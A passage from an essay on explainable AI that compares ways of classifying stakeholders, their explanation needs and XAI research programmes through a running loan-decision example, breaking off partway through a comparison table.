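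They use the roles to work out what kind of information people need. Creators need explanations of individual outputs and information about the system's inner workings and training data. Executors mostly need only the explanations. Data-subjects never see an output, so explanations of outputs do not help them. For example, a past borrower might ask the lender to delete her records. If the lender uses a neural network, deleting them does not affect its decisions until someone retrains it, but a program that compares each applicant with stored past cases would change immediately. The past borrower could not learn this from our applicant's refusal letter.

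Preece and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the six roles, sort people by why they want explanations. Developers want to test and improve their applications. Theorists want to understand AI itself, especially neural networks. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Users want to decide how to act on an output, or to justify what they did. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists care more about how a system works inside, while users and ethicists care more about what it does, though they admit this may be an overgeneralization.

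*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each group by its typical occupations, domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goal. Its operators, for instance, are doctors and bankers with high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, who use a model's outputs to support decisions. The table shows where the people involved in the loan fall in all three classifications.

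| Person | Role (Tomsett and colleagues) | Motive (Preece and colleagues) | Profile (Dhar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the scoring model | Creator | Developer | Developer: low domain, high technical knowledge |
| Academic who studies how such models work | Creator | Theorist | Developer, with the same profile |
| Senior staff who set the lending policy | Executor | User | Closest to operator |
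| Loan officer | Operator, also executor if free to overrule the score | User | Operator: high domain, low technical knowledge |
| Applicant | Decision-subject | User, or ethicist if able to challenge the decision | Subject: low domain, low technical knowledge |
| Past borrower whose records trained the model | Data-subject | Ethicist, if worried about how the lender uses the records | No clear place |
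| Regulator | Examiner | Ethicist | Validator: medium domain, medium technical knowledge |

Some disagreements about how to group stakeholders matter little, such as whether a bank that only wants to debug its model should treat academics and developers alike. Others affect the explanations people receive. A bank that puts loan officers and applicants in one group of users may send them the same explanation, although the officer has to judge the application and the applicant wants to borrow.

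Now suppose the loan officer has a degree in statistics. The officer's role and motive are the same as before, but Dhar and colleagues' profile is wrong about this officer's technical knowledge. A designer who relied on any of the three classifications might offer only a simplified explanation when the formula would be more useful. Dhar and colleagues point out that one person can belong to several groups and that they intend their table as guidance, but this does not solve the problem, because the officer has not become a developer or an auditor and still knows more than the table assumes.

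### Knowledge instead of roles

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem to confusing what people know with what they need. One classification it criticizes comes from *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), which divides the people involved in interpretability work into model builders, breakers and consumers. Doctors and patients are both consumers of a diagnostic model, but they probably need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. Ranking people from novice to expert does not help much either, because someone can be an expert in one thing and a novice in another.

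Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people by three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. People can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the domain the data come from, and the milieu, or the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the system. For the loan, this gives nine combinations of knowledge and context.

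| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Knowing how training sets a model's weights | Being able to run SHAP | Having a feel for which settings tend to work |
| Lending | Knowing theories of credit risk | Being able to read a credit report | Remembering why one missed a payment |
| Milieu | Knowing the history of redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods | Being used to automated decisions elsewhere | Having grown up in such a neighbourhood |

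The officer with the statistics degree has formal knowledge relevant to machine learning, plus instrumental and personal knowledge of lending. The applicant may know things that the developer does not. For example, if a model penalized certain postcodes, someone from a redlined neighbourhood might recognize the pattern sooner than the person who trained the model. Suresh and colleagues use lending to argue that an explanation limited to the model and its data is incomplete, because it leaves out how policies such as redlining produced the differences in the data.

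They describe needs separately, at three levels. The highest level consists of long-term goals, which are understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving a model, complying with regulations, deciding what to do with an output and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. A loan officer might do this to decide whether to follow a score, and an applicant's lawyer might do it to challenge the score. Every objective can be shared by more than one group. For example, users who notice errors can help improve a model, and activists can contest decisions that affect other people.

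To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers on interpretability systems or their users. Of these, 15 included people with formal knowledge of machine learning and 23 included people with instrumental knowledge of it, but only two mentioned personal knowledge of it. This shows that the framework can reveal gaps in the literature, but not that explanations designed with it work better.

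The framework is also harder to use than a list of roles. Even if each person either has or lacks each of the nine kinds of knowledge, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, without counting their objectives. A bank can tell from an application form that someone is an applicant, but it would have to ask whether they can read a formula.

### Needs along the supply chain

Most classifications assume one organization with one system, but a bank may get its software from another company, which may have built it on a third company's model. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, studied such arrangements for large language models, the kind behind chatbots. They interviewed 71 people at ten private organizations, including developers, lawyers, product managers and customer service staff, as well as people who used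 the systems.

Most XAI methods explain a system's outputs, but some stakeholders need other information. Suppose a bank buys a program that uses a language model to write its refusal letters. The software company that makes the program wants to know what data the model learned from, so that it can choose a suitable model. The company's lawyers want to know whether the model's developer had the right to use those data. Only the bank's quality team, which wants to know why the program wrote a particular letter, is asking about an output.

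In the interviews, 53 per cent of participants said they needed information about the language model's design decisions, and 47 per cent wanted the reasons for an output. Developers and testers mostly wanted technical details to help them select and debug models. Product managers and designers wanted information they could pass on to customers or ethics boards. Quality assessors needed to know who the eventual users were to check for bias against those users, but could not get this information from their position in the chain.

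These are early results, and the comparisons between groups are weak. All the end-users in the comparison wanted to know who had created the model, but only 2 per cent of participants overall did. Even out of 71 people, that is no more than one person, so the end-user group can't have been larger than that. The published percentages also work out to whole numbers of people if the total is 45, but not if it is 71, so they may cover only some of the interviews.

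Balayn and colleagues warn against defining needs only by what people ask for. Several people whose organizations deployed AI systems said they did not know what harm the systems could do, and so could not ask about it. Likewise, if our applicant doesn't know that a lender can mix up two people's records, they have no reason to ask whether it has happened.

### Who receives explanations in practice

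For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organizations about how they use explanations. Explanations of individual outputs went mostly to machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before deployment. Few reached end users or the people affected by the decisions. In the loan case, the developer would look at attributions for a sample of test applicants, while our applicant would be told only that the loan was refused.

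Later work suggests that engineers still use explanations mainly for their own purposes. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with people who build news recommendation systems, cites research that found engineers in various fields using explainability tools mostly for debugging and model development. It also cites a finding that data scientists often overtrust and misuse these tools. Technical knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use an explanation well, even one designed for people like them.

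### When different groups see the same explanation

A designer can use classifications to predict where groups will differ, but not to confirm that the differences exist. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl proposed testing for them by giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and ordinary passengers in self-driving cars, and comparing their reactions.

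Ehsan and colleagues then compared people with and without a background in AI. According to the summary in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), participants saw three kinds of explanation for a program's actions: sentences that justified the actions, sentences that did not, and bare numbers from the program's calculations. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical reasoning, even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without one saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

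A survey that measured only how much people trusted the numbers could have missed this difference, which matters to designers because the two groups might need different remedies. A loan officer with a technical background may need a reminder that −1.5 is only as reliable as the weights behind it, while an applicant may first need to know what the number means.

Studies published since then have found that groups differ mainly in which explanations they can use, and less in whether they want them. In one survey in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), participants said how much they wanted explanations for 14 systems, some with AI and some without. People with a computer science background wanted fewer explanations of conventional software than others did, but about as many explanations of AI. More experienced participants generally found the XAI tools they tried easy to understand, while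 only one of the less experienced participants did. A lender could therefore expect both engineers and applicants to want explanations, but to need different ones.

Knowledge seems to help people understand an explanation only if it is the kind the explanation requires. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 36 people with different levels of expertise used explanations of an AutoML system, which builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed what explanations should offer under the EU's data protection law, and several found the examples hard to understand, including one who pointed out that they were a lawyer. Similarly, a regulator's lawyers could know lending law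 well and still get little from a SHAP chart.

Two other studies asked different groups to rate the same formats:

| | *ContextualSHAP* | *Perspectives on Explanation Formats* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 lay people and 2 doctors | Dairy farmers and software providers in Germany |
| What they saw | A SHAP chart alone, with general text, and with text adapted to the context | Several formats, including text, rules, time series and comparisons with the herd |
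| Measure | Ratings from 1 to 5 of how understandable each version was, and interviews | Ratings of comprehensibility and trust, and comments |
| Result | Lay people gained most from adapted text, and doctors preferred brevity | Mostly similar ratings, such as medians of 4.5 and 4.0 for how comprehensible the text was |

The results of *ContextualSHAP* (2025) fit the idea that lay people need more context than experts, but two doctors are too few to represent their profession. In *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), the clearest difference was that software providers expected farmers to trust the time series more than the farmers did. The study is small and, by its own account, not representative, but it gives a good reason to ask a group directly instead of asking the people who build its software.

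These findings are evidence of some differences between groups, especially in how well people understand technical explanations. They are weaker evidence about what each group needs. Someone may rate a chart as clear and still be unable to use it, and most of these studies did not give people the decisions they would face in their own work.

Some needs may also be common to most groups. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review of earlier research, including *Do stakeholder needs differ?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues), that stakeholders want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour. In Rossberg and colleagues' example, a lender tells an applicant that their "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but a loan officer might be as puzzled by "character"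 as the applicant.

### Rewriting one explanation for three audiences

If groups do need different explanations and each is produced separately, the letter sent to an applicant might contradict what an auditor reads. Preece and colleagues suggested combining the explanations in one object with three layers. The bottom layer would connect the explanation to the model's internal states, the middle one would give the reasons for an output in meaningful terms, and the top one would provide assurance that the system follows the relevant policies. Each group would open the layers it needs.

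XstrAI, a system that Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, also rewrites one source for each audience. The source is a record of the prediction, the input values and their SHAP attributions, and it is the same for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. One language-model agent plans the text for a particular reader, another writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can request up to two revisions. In the terms of Bohlender and Köhl's 2019 definition, XstrAI starts with fixed information and changes its representation, though it can lose some of the information in rewriting.

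Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 cases from models that predict diabetes and stroke, with three other language models as judges. The judges matched every text to its intended audience and, on average, ranked XstrAI's texts for clinicians and patients above the alternatives. For data scientists, they gave higher ranks to texts from a single prompt that only named the audience. The judges' rankings for clinicians agreed poorly, with scores of 0.34 and 0.45, well below the 0.80 that Musicco and colleagues use as their reliability threshold.

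Only 15 people took part in the human evaluation, five for each audience. The clinicians were medical specialists and the data scientists worked in their field, both with at least three years' experience. The "patients" were lay people without medical or technical backgrounds, and they were not reading about their own health. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians rated their understanding of the texts at 4.7, the lay people at 4.2 and the data scientists at 3.9. But each group rated only the texts written for it, so the ratings cannot show whether clinicians would have understood the patient version just as well, or whether any group needed its own version.

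Rewriting an explanation for patients can also obscure the direction of each input's contribution. On a measure of how well a text preserves these directions, where 1 is perfect, XstrAI's texts for clinicians and data scientists scored 1.00, but its patient texts scored only 0.70. Patient texts generated with a single prompt scored 0.99. A language model extracted the directions for these scores. A simpler method based on keywords gave the patient texts from both approaches much lower scores.

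In one case, XstrAI's checking agent caught a draft that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the prediction. A loan letter could contain the same mistake for an applicant who earns £45,000, has missed one payment, and gets the loan with a score of exactly 0. Compared with the average applicant, the income adds 0.5 to the score and the missed payment subtracts 0.5. A letter that named both as reasons for the approval would be easy to read, but might lead the applicant to think that missing another payment does no harm.

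However well an explanation is rewritten, it can only use the information in the record. XstrAI's record contains attributions, so a letter based on it could not tell our applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. If groups need different information and not just different wording, the shared record has to contain more.

### A record that different groups can query

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes maintaining one record of what people have learned about a model throughout its use, and answering each group's questions from it. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. Developers ask where the model fails, workers ask why it rejected a batch, and auditors ask whether it treats different populations consistently.

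The record contains observations of the model's behaviour and a simpler, readable model that must agree with all of them. An algorithm revises the readable model if a new observation contradicts it. The record also documents the assumptions and changes so outsiders can check them. Müller and colleagues borrow this standard of agreement from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a good theory must fit everything observed but need not describe hidden causes correctly. They do not claim that the readable model reasons like the original.

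The imaginary lending network described earlier matches the loan formula only up to an income of £60,000. As long as all recorded applicants earn less than that, the formula fits every observation, so it could serve as the readable model. Then the network refuses the applicant with an income of £70,000 and three missed payments, whom the formula would approve, so the formula has to change. Before this application, an auditor who used the record to check how the network treats high incomes would have got a wrong answer, even though the record met its standard.

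Such a record could give the applicant a counterfactual and the auditor a summary of all decisions. Drawing both from the same readable model would avoid some contradictions between them. It would not ensure that either person understands the explanation, because someone still has to put it into a suitable form. Müller and colleagues built a complete record for one neural network that classifies tabular data. They list as contributions the concept, the design requirements derived from it and this proof of concept, but no test with developers, operators or auditors. Their approach assumes that the model stays fixed, but a lender may retrain its model every month.

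### Whether people differ more within groups than between them

Designing one version of an explanation per group makes sense only if the group's members are reasonably similar, and there are signs that they often are not. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites a study in which engineers needed different explanations depending on their backgrounds and tasks. In the dairy study, one participant praised the herd comparison for its clarity in large herds, while another found it unclear for herds of that size.

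Suppose four applicants and four loan officers read the loan formula and then predict ten decisions each. The applicants get 2, 4, 8 and 10 right, and the officers get 4, 6, 8 and 10. The officers do better on average, with 7 against 6, but the difference between the averages accounts for only 0.25 of the 7.75 variance across all eight scores, or about 3 per cent. Knowing someone's group would therefore barely help the lender predict how well they can use the formula.

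If groups are too coarse, lenders might try to adapt explanations to individual traits. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could work by recruiting 149 people online to check a program that flagged offensive comments. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, in which LIME marked the ten most important words in each comment. The researchers recorded age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness, a trait associated with curiosity about new ideas, were related to how well people actually understood the system.

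This is good evidence against designing a different letter for every personality type. People may still have differed in how well they understood, for reasons nobody measured. It is also weak evidence about stakeholder groups, since all participants did the same job with the same goal. A sample of engineers, moderators and people whose comments the program had flagged might have produced a different result.

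The objection is stronger for knowledge than for goals. An applicant who is an accountant will find the formula much easier to understand than one who avoids numbers, but both want to borrow, and neither has to decide about a stranger's loan. The lender can therefore infer something from their role about which questions they are likely to ask, even if it can infer little about the form the answer should take. Questions also vary within a role, because one refused applicant may want to contest the decision and another to apply again.

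### A study that could settle the question

Giving two groups the same explanation would show whether one understands it better, but not whether they need different explanations. Suppose applicants get 6 of 10 predictions right with the formula and 9 with the note about points, while loan officers get 7 right with the formula and 9 with the note. The officers understand the formula better than the applicants do, but both groups do better with the note. The lender would have reason to give the officers a different explanation only if they did better with the formula.

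A decisive study would therefore give several explanations to every group. It would recruit real loan applicants, working loan officers and auditors, and test their knowledge of statistics and lending beforehand. It would include applicants who are accountants and officers with statistics degrees, to separate the effect of role from the effect of knowledge. Each person would see the formula, the attribution and the counterfactual in random order, each for several different decisions of similar difficulty.

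Before seeing any explanation, participants would say what they wanted to find out, which would show whether their goals differ. Afterwards, everyone would do the same tasks, such as predicting new decisions, finding a change that leads to approval and noticing an incorrect record. Researchers could then divide the scores into parts:

score = explanation + group + (group × explanation) + person + (person × explanation) + chance

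The term "group × explanation" captures whether different groups do best with different explanations, and "person × explanation" captures whether individuals within a group do. Each person needs to see several decisions with each explanation so that a stable advantage with, say, the formula can be distinguished from a few lucky answers. Rossberg and colleagues faced a similar problem when developing their questionnaire with 1,440 participants, because ratings depended on both the person and the input. Their questionnaire measures only how well people think they understand an input, but it could help exclude inputs like "character" that would confuse everyone.

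If the group term remained large after the researchers accounted for knowledge, lenders would have good reason to write a separate explanation for each role. If it disappeared, Suresh and colleagues would be right to classify people by knowledge instead of role, and lenders should ask people what they know or let them choose a format. Large differences between individuals with the same role and similar knowledge would favour explanations that adapt in conversation. If both terms were small, lenders could send everyone the explanation that worked best overall.

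## Dimensions for comparing research programmes

Such a study could compare the formula, the attribution and the counterfactual because people can use all three for the same tasks. Much of XAI research cannot be compared in this way. Some researchers look for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval, while others trace how components inside a neural network pass information to each other. Both groups call their results explanations, but it is not obvious what comparing them would measure.

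Choosing a scale for comparing findings requires deciding whom the explanation is for and why they want it. The imaginary lending network ignores income above £60,000 and so refuses the applicant with £70,000 and three missed payments. A counterfactual method could show this applicant that they would have been approved with two missed payments, since 6 − 2 − 3.5 = 0.5. A researcher who examined the network could instead find the component that cuts off income at £60,000. The component would score far higher on how much of the network's behaviour a finding predicts, while the counterfactual would score far higher on how much it helps the applicant get a loan.

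### Explanations as means to an end

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers propose different methods because they pursue different ends. He takes his framework from means-end epistemology, which judges ways of forming beliefs by whether they serve a person's epistemic ends, or what the person wants to know or understand. In his example, Anne wants to hold only true beliefs. She thinks a lender refused her because her salary is too low, but her application had two digits of her salary swapped. Given her end, she ought to adopt means that would lead her to correct the mistake.

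Buchholz uses four variables to describe XAI problems. The topic is what needs explaining, the stakeholder is the person who receives the explanation, the goal is the reason for explaining, and the instrument is the method that produces the explanation. Topic and stakeholder, which correspond to aspect and audience in the relational definitions, together determine an epistemic end. His central principle is that one ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that end.

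He insists on both halves of "if and only if". Without "if", a lender could ignore an instrument that would help the applicant understand, and without "only if", it could use one that would not help, such as program code sent to someone who cannot read it. Privacy rules or trade secrets may prevent a lender from using a suitable instrument, but he holds that in principle the lender still ought to use it.

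Several instruments can serve the same purpose, but fewer are suitable when the purpose is more specific. A lender that only wants to explain the refusal can use the formula, the attribution or the counterfactual. If the explanation is for an applicant who does not read formulas, the formula is unsuitable. If it must also tell the applicant what income would have been enough, the attribution is unsuitable too, which leaves the sentence about £45,000 and perhaps the note about points.

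Buchholz applies the scheme to four methods. He discusses their goals separately, but they fit into the same table.

| Method | Topic | Stakeholder | Instrument | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions in one region of the data | Operators and executors | A simple model that approximates the original in that region | Trust in the system |
| Counterfactuals | How inputs relate to outputs | Decision-subjects | Statements of what would have changed the output | Understanding a decision, contesting it, getting a better one later |
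| Hendricks and colleagues (2016) | How inputs relate to outputs | Operators and executors | Sentences about the visible features that distinguish one category from another | Trust in the system |
| Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) | The system's internal state | Operators and executors | Sentences about the parts of a scene to which the system attends | Predicting what a self-driving car will do |

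The last two methods show why an explanation's form does not reliably indicate its topic. Hendricks and colleagues' method might explain that a bird in a photograph is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. These features are in the picture and typical of the species. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues' method might use the same form to explain that a car is driving forward because its lane is free of other cars, but this explanation depends on what the controlling system was attending to.

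Buchholz is less convincing when he says it is no coincidence that four different ends come with four different instruments. The table records what the inventors intended, not whether each instrument furthers its end or whether another would do so just as well. He also says that one instrument can serve several ends. A different stakeholder, such as a loan officer advising the applicant, could use the sentence about £45,000 too. A lender can use the principle to decide what to find out about an instrument, but only evidence from people who use the instrument can show whether it works.

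### When an explanation serves a further goal

An explanation can be an end in itself or a means to something else, such as contesting a loan refusal. Buchholz calls a longer series, in which each end is a means to the next, a cascade and recommends working backwards through it. A lender would start with the applicant's goal, ask what the applicant has to understand to achieve it, and only then choose an explanation method.

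A counterfactual can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Karimi and colleagues, whom Buchholz quotes, object that counterfactuals ignore the causal relationships in the world where people act on them. Suppose the lender also deducted a point from anyone with less than a year in their job. Our applicant has been in their job longer than that, so the sentence about £45,000 would still be true. But if the applicant reached £45,000 by changing jobs, the new score would be 4.5 − 1 − 1 − 3.5 = −1, and the lender would refuse again.

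Buchholz concludes that counterfactuals should not be used to tell people how to get a different result, though they remain suitable for contesting a decision. This conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals in general, because the method in the example would only need to account for what else changes when somebody earns more.

His account covers only methods for explaining opaque models. He also explicitly sets aside using a readable model from the start, although that choice often comes before choosing an explanation method. The principle does not require this restriction. A lender that has not yet built its model could treat a readable formula as one more instrument and ask whether it furthers the end better than a neural network with LIME.

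### One person with several questions

Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) offers another framework for deciding which methods people should use. As Buchholz presents it, the framework starts from the stakeholder. Different elements of a system are epistemically relevant to different stakeholders, so each stakeholder needs an explanation that addresses the elements relevant to them. These might be the weights 0.1 and 1 for a developer, and the recorded income and missed payment for an applicant.

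Buchholz objects that the same stakeholder can ask for different explanations. A loan applicant with an interest in machine learning might want to know both why the lender refused her and how the system works internally. Her role is the same in both cases, so a framework has to specify the topic of the explanation as well as the stakeholder's role.

A defender of Zednik could reply that one person can be both a decision-subject and an examiner. But then the person's question determines their role, so a designer would still have to ask about the question's topic.

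*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) offers one way to separate a loan applicant's questions, by applying neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis for information-processing systems to AI. The computational level concerns the task, which for the lender is to judge who will repay. The algorithmic level concerns the process that solves the task, such as a weighted sum or a particular type of neural network. The implementational level covers the settings of one specific model and the hardware that runs it. Yao adds a level for the system's social role, which covers questions such as whether a bank should let a score decide about loans at all. The same applicant could ask questions at all four levels.

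### The change an explanation makes possible

Yao also proposes classifying explanations by what they help people change. The idea comes from James Woodward's account of causes, in which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or its probability. An explanation is useful if it identifies something people can manipulate to bring about the change they want. The classification has four types, each with a counterpart in the loan case.

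| Type of explanation | Where people intervene | Examples in Yao's paper | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | A particular trained model, to change its outputs | LIME, Shapley values | The missed payment took one point off this score |
| Expectation | The model's design, to guarantee how it behaves in general | Models that add up separate contributions, guarantees against manipulated inputs | Nobody who earns less than £35,000 will get a loan |
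| Explication | The presentation, to help a particular person understand | Better interfaces, displays that contrast two cases | The note about points |
| Role | The people and rules around the model | Human review, regulation | Who may overrule a score, and on what grounds |

The types depend on one another. An explication needs a correct diagnosis behind it, because the note about points is worthless if it does not match what the model computes. But even an accurate diagnosis does not settle whether the bank should use the model. Yao compares a diagnosis to the flight recorder of a crashed aeroplane. The recorder shows the state of the plane before the crash, but investigators also look at pilots, maintenance and operating procedures, and they recommend how to prevent the next accident. Yao therefore suggests calling most current XAI methods "AI model diagnostics".

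This classification indicates how to judge each type of explanation: by whether it enables the intended change. It also stretches the word "explanation" to include safeguards, such as a rule that a loan officer must review every refusal. An applicant who learned of that rule would still not know why the lender refused the loan. But including such rules is a useful reminder that no method for explaining a model can do everything people ask of XAI.

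### What an explanation connects

Most classifications describe the explanation methods themselves. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classifies methods for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with text. One of its dimensions is which things an explanation relates to each other, and this also applies to lending networks.

| Relation | A finding about a lending network |
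|---|---|
| Input to output | An extra missed payment lowers the score by one point |
| Concept to output | "Unstable finances", a concept that covers several inputs, lowers the score |
| Input to internal state | A pattern of activity carries information about the applicant's sex |
| Internal component to internal component | One component passes income on to the next only up to £60,000 |

Readers can easily mistake a finding about how a network's input relates to its internal state for one about how its input relates to its output. In probing, for example, researchers train a small program to read a property such as an applicant's sex from the network's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it in its decisions. A regulator who took the finding as proof of discrimination would be making this mistake.

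Calderon and Reichart also distinguish methods by scope and access. A local explanation covers a single case, which is what customers and doctors usually need, while a global one covers a model's general behaviour. Some methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so a regulator could use them to test every lender's model in the same way, but they cannot explain what happens inside the model. Other methods need access to the model's internals.

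To see how researchers use these methods, Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers up to 2024. A language model selected 2,009 as relevant and labelled them. One author checked 100 by hand and found that over 90 per cent of the labels for each property were correct.

| Field | Local | Global | Needs access to the particular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 57.3% | 42.7% | 84.6% |
| Medicine and psychology | 66.5% | 33.5% | 76.7% |
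| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.6% |
| Social sciences, economics and education | 57.7% | 42.3% | 76.9% |

Calderon and Reichart interpret the differences between fields as evidence that the fields have different needs. The contrast between medicine and neuroscience fits this interpretation well, because doctors treat individual patients and neuroscientists look for general patterns. In neuroscience, 64 per cent of the papers used probing, often to compare a model's internal activity with brain activity. Calderon and Reichart also claim that social scientists prefer global explanations, but their figures do not support this. In the social sciences, local explanations are more common than global ones, and their share is almost the same as in NLP.

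The explanation methods people use are an imperfect sign of what they need. Papers on relations between internal components were five times as common in NLP as outside it, which may mean that people outside NLP care less about such relations or find the methods hard to apply. Calderon and Reichart attribute much of the popularity of LIME and SHAP outside NLP to convenient software. Convenience may also explain the rise of written accounts that language models give of their own answers, since a user can ask for one in a single sentence. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 outside NLP, such accounts featured in 48.7 per cent of the papers that used large language models and 6.2 per cent of the rest.

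### Why classifications multiply

Calderon and Reichart distinguish four relations, two scopes, two kinds of access to the model and four forms of presentation (scores, visualizations, examples and text). They also distinguish explanations that arise as part of the prediction from those produced afterwards. Even these simple distinctions give 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 128 possible combinations. Counterfactual methods alone fall into several, because they can be local or global and may or may not need access to the model.

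*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) compares recent reviews of XAI and finds that they start from different questions. One sorts methods by their technical properties, another by which stakeholders need them at which stage of a system's life, and others help developers choose a technique. A review that answers one of these questions leaves the others open, so an author with a different question needs another classification. New methods complicate classification further by combining old ones. For example, some are both feature attributions and counterfactuals because they use SHAP to find the most influential inputs and then search for a counterfactual that changes those inputs first.

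Zhong therefore describes how a method produces an explanation instead of assigning it to a single category. The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) has five roles, which a method can use in any order, repeat or leave out. For the sentence about £45,000, they could work as follows:

- **Data interpretation** establishes which inputs can change. The applicant might earn more, but the missed payment stays on record for now.
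- **Model interpretation** reads the structure that the model actually uses, such as the weights in the formula. A lender with an opaque model would leave this out.
- **Post-hoc analysis** searches for the smallest rise in income that would be enough.
- **Output interpretation** records what the model does with the new input. At £45,000 the score is 0, which means approval.
- **Aggregation** selects the findings that answer the applicant's question and puts them into words.

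Each claim comes with a record of its source, assumptions and limitations, and anything missing from the record counts as unresolved. In the version of the loan case with the rule about new jobs, the lender might want to advise the applicant to reapply once they earn £45,000. The record would show that nobody had checked whether the applicant could earn that much without changing jobs.

The framework also separates explanations that look identical to the people who receive them but are based on different evidence. Suppose a lender publishes the rule "We refuse anyone with a missed payment who earns less than £45,000". If the lender's program uses this rule, the explanation comes from reading the model. If an analyst obtained the rule by fitting a simple model to a neural network's outputs, it is an approximation and may have exceptions.

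Zhong shows that many kinds of methods can be described in this way, including attributions, counterfactuals, readable rules and studies of neural circuits. The framework does not rank these methods. It records how an explanation came about, and an explanation with a complete record can still be false or one that nobody understands. Zhong did all the coding alone, and no one has yet tested whether other people would assign the same roles. The comparison with other frameworks covers only three deliberately chosen methods.

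### Whether a correct explanation exists

Two methods may fill the same roles and still rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the papers that introduced well-known methods to identify what the inventors assumed about whether a correct explanation exists (ontology) and how far people can know it (epistemology). It derives four paradigms from these assumptions.

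| Paradigm | Does a correct explanation exist? | How can people know it? | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes | Completely, by analysing the model | Plain gradients |
| Contemporary realist | Yes | Only from a particular standpoint | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals, some mechanistic work |
| Interpretivist | Only in the human mind | By building explanations that match human understanding | Layer-wise relevance propagation, inherently interpretable models |
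| Postmodernist | Only in relation to something else | By making comparisons | Integrated Gradients, language models' explanations of their own outputs |

Plain gradients, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients are technically similar methods that work backwards from a network's output to map the parts of the input that mattered, yet each belongs to a different paradigm. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparisons between paradigms may be difficult or even meaningless. If they are right, researchers could not compare all feature attributions on one scale, let alone compare attributions with circuits.

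The loan attribution supports part of this, because its two figures swapped places when the applicant was compared with someone other than the average applicant. An attribution is correct only relative to such a comparison, which is the assumption Mattioli and colleagues find in Integrated Gradients. But once two researchers agree on the comparison, they can check their attributions against the formula and find any mistakes.

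A method's paradigm also depends on how its inventors defended it. Mattioli and colleagues call layer-wise relevance propagation interpretivist partly because the original paper justified it by showing that its maps looked sensible. Someone else could test the same maps by altering the highlighted parts of the input and observing the output. Mattioli and colleagues also classify inherently interpretable models as interpretivist, because the designers imitated human reasoning, but Rudin defends such models because they are their own explanations, whatever a reader expects. Mattioli and colleagues accept that later researchers can justify a method within another paradigm. Their analysis is therefore more useful as a guide to choosing tests than as a reason to give up comparison. If a method claims only to match human expectations, asking people whether its maps look sensible is a fair test,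 but it provides little evidence about what the model computes.

### Five research programmes side by side

The next table applies these dimensions to five research programmes. Most entries draw on Buchholz, Calderon and Reichart, and Zhong. Some come from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that calls for a change in the field's priorities. Entries in italics are inferences that no source states directly.

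| Programme | Aspect | Audience | Goal | Representation | Access needed | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input counted towards one output | People who use the output | Trust in the system | Scores, often as bars or colours | Inputs and outputs, for some methods also internals | Altering high-scoring inputs affects the output as the scores suggest |
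| Counterfactuals | Which changes to the input would change the output | People affected by the decision | Understanding, contesting or changing a decision | A sentence or an altered example | Often only inputs and outputs | The change alters the output, and the person could make it |
| Inherently interpretable models | How the model gets from input to output | Potentially everyone | *Checking a model before relying on it* | The model's own weights, rules or examples | A model built to be readable | *Readers can work out the output, and the model is accurate enough* |
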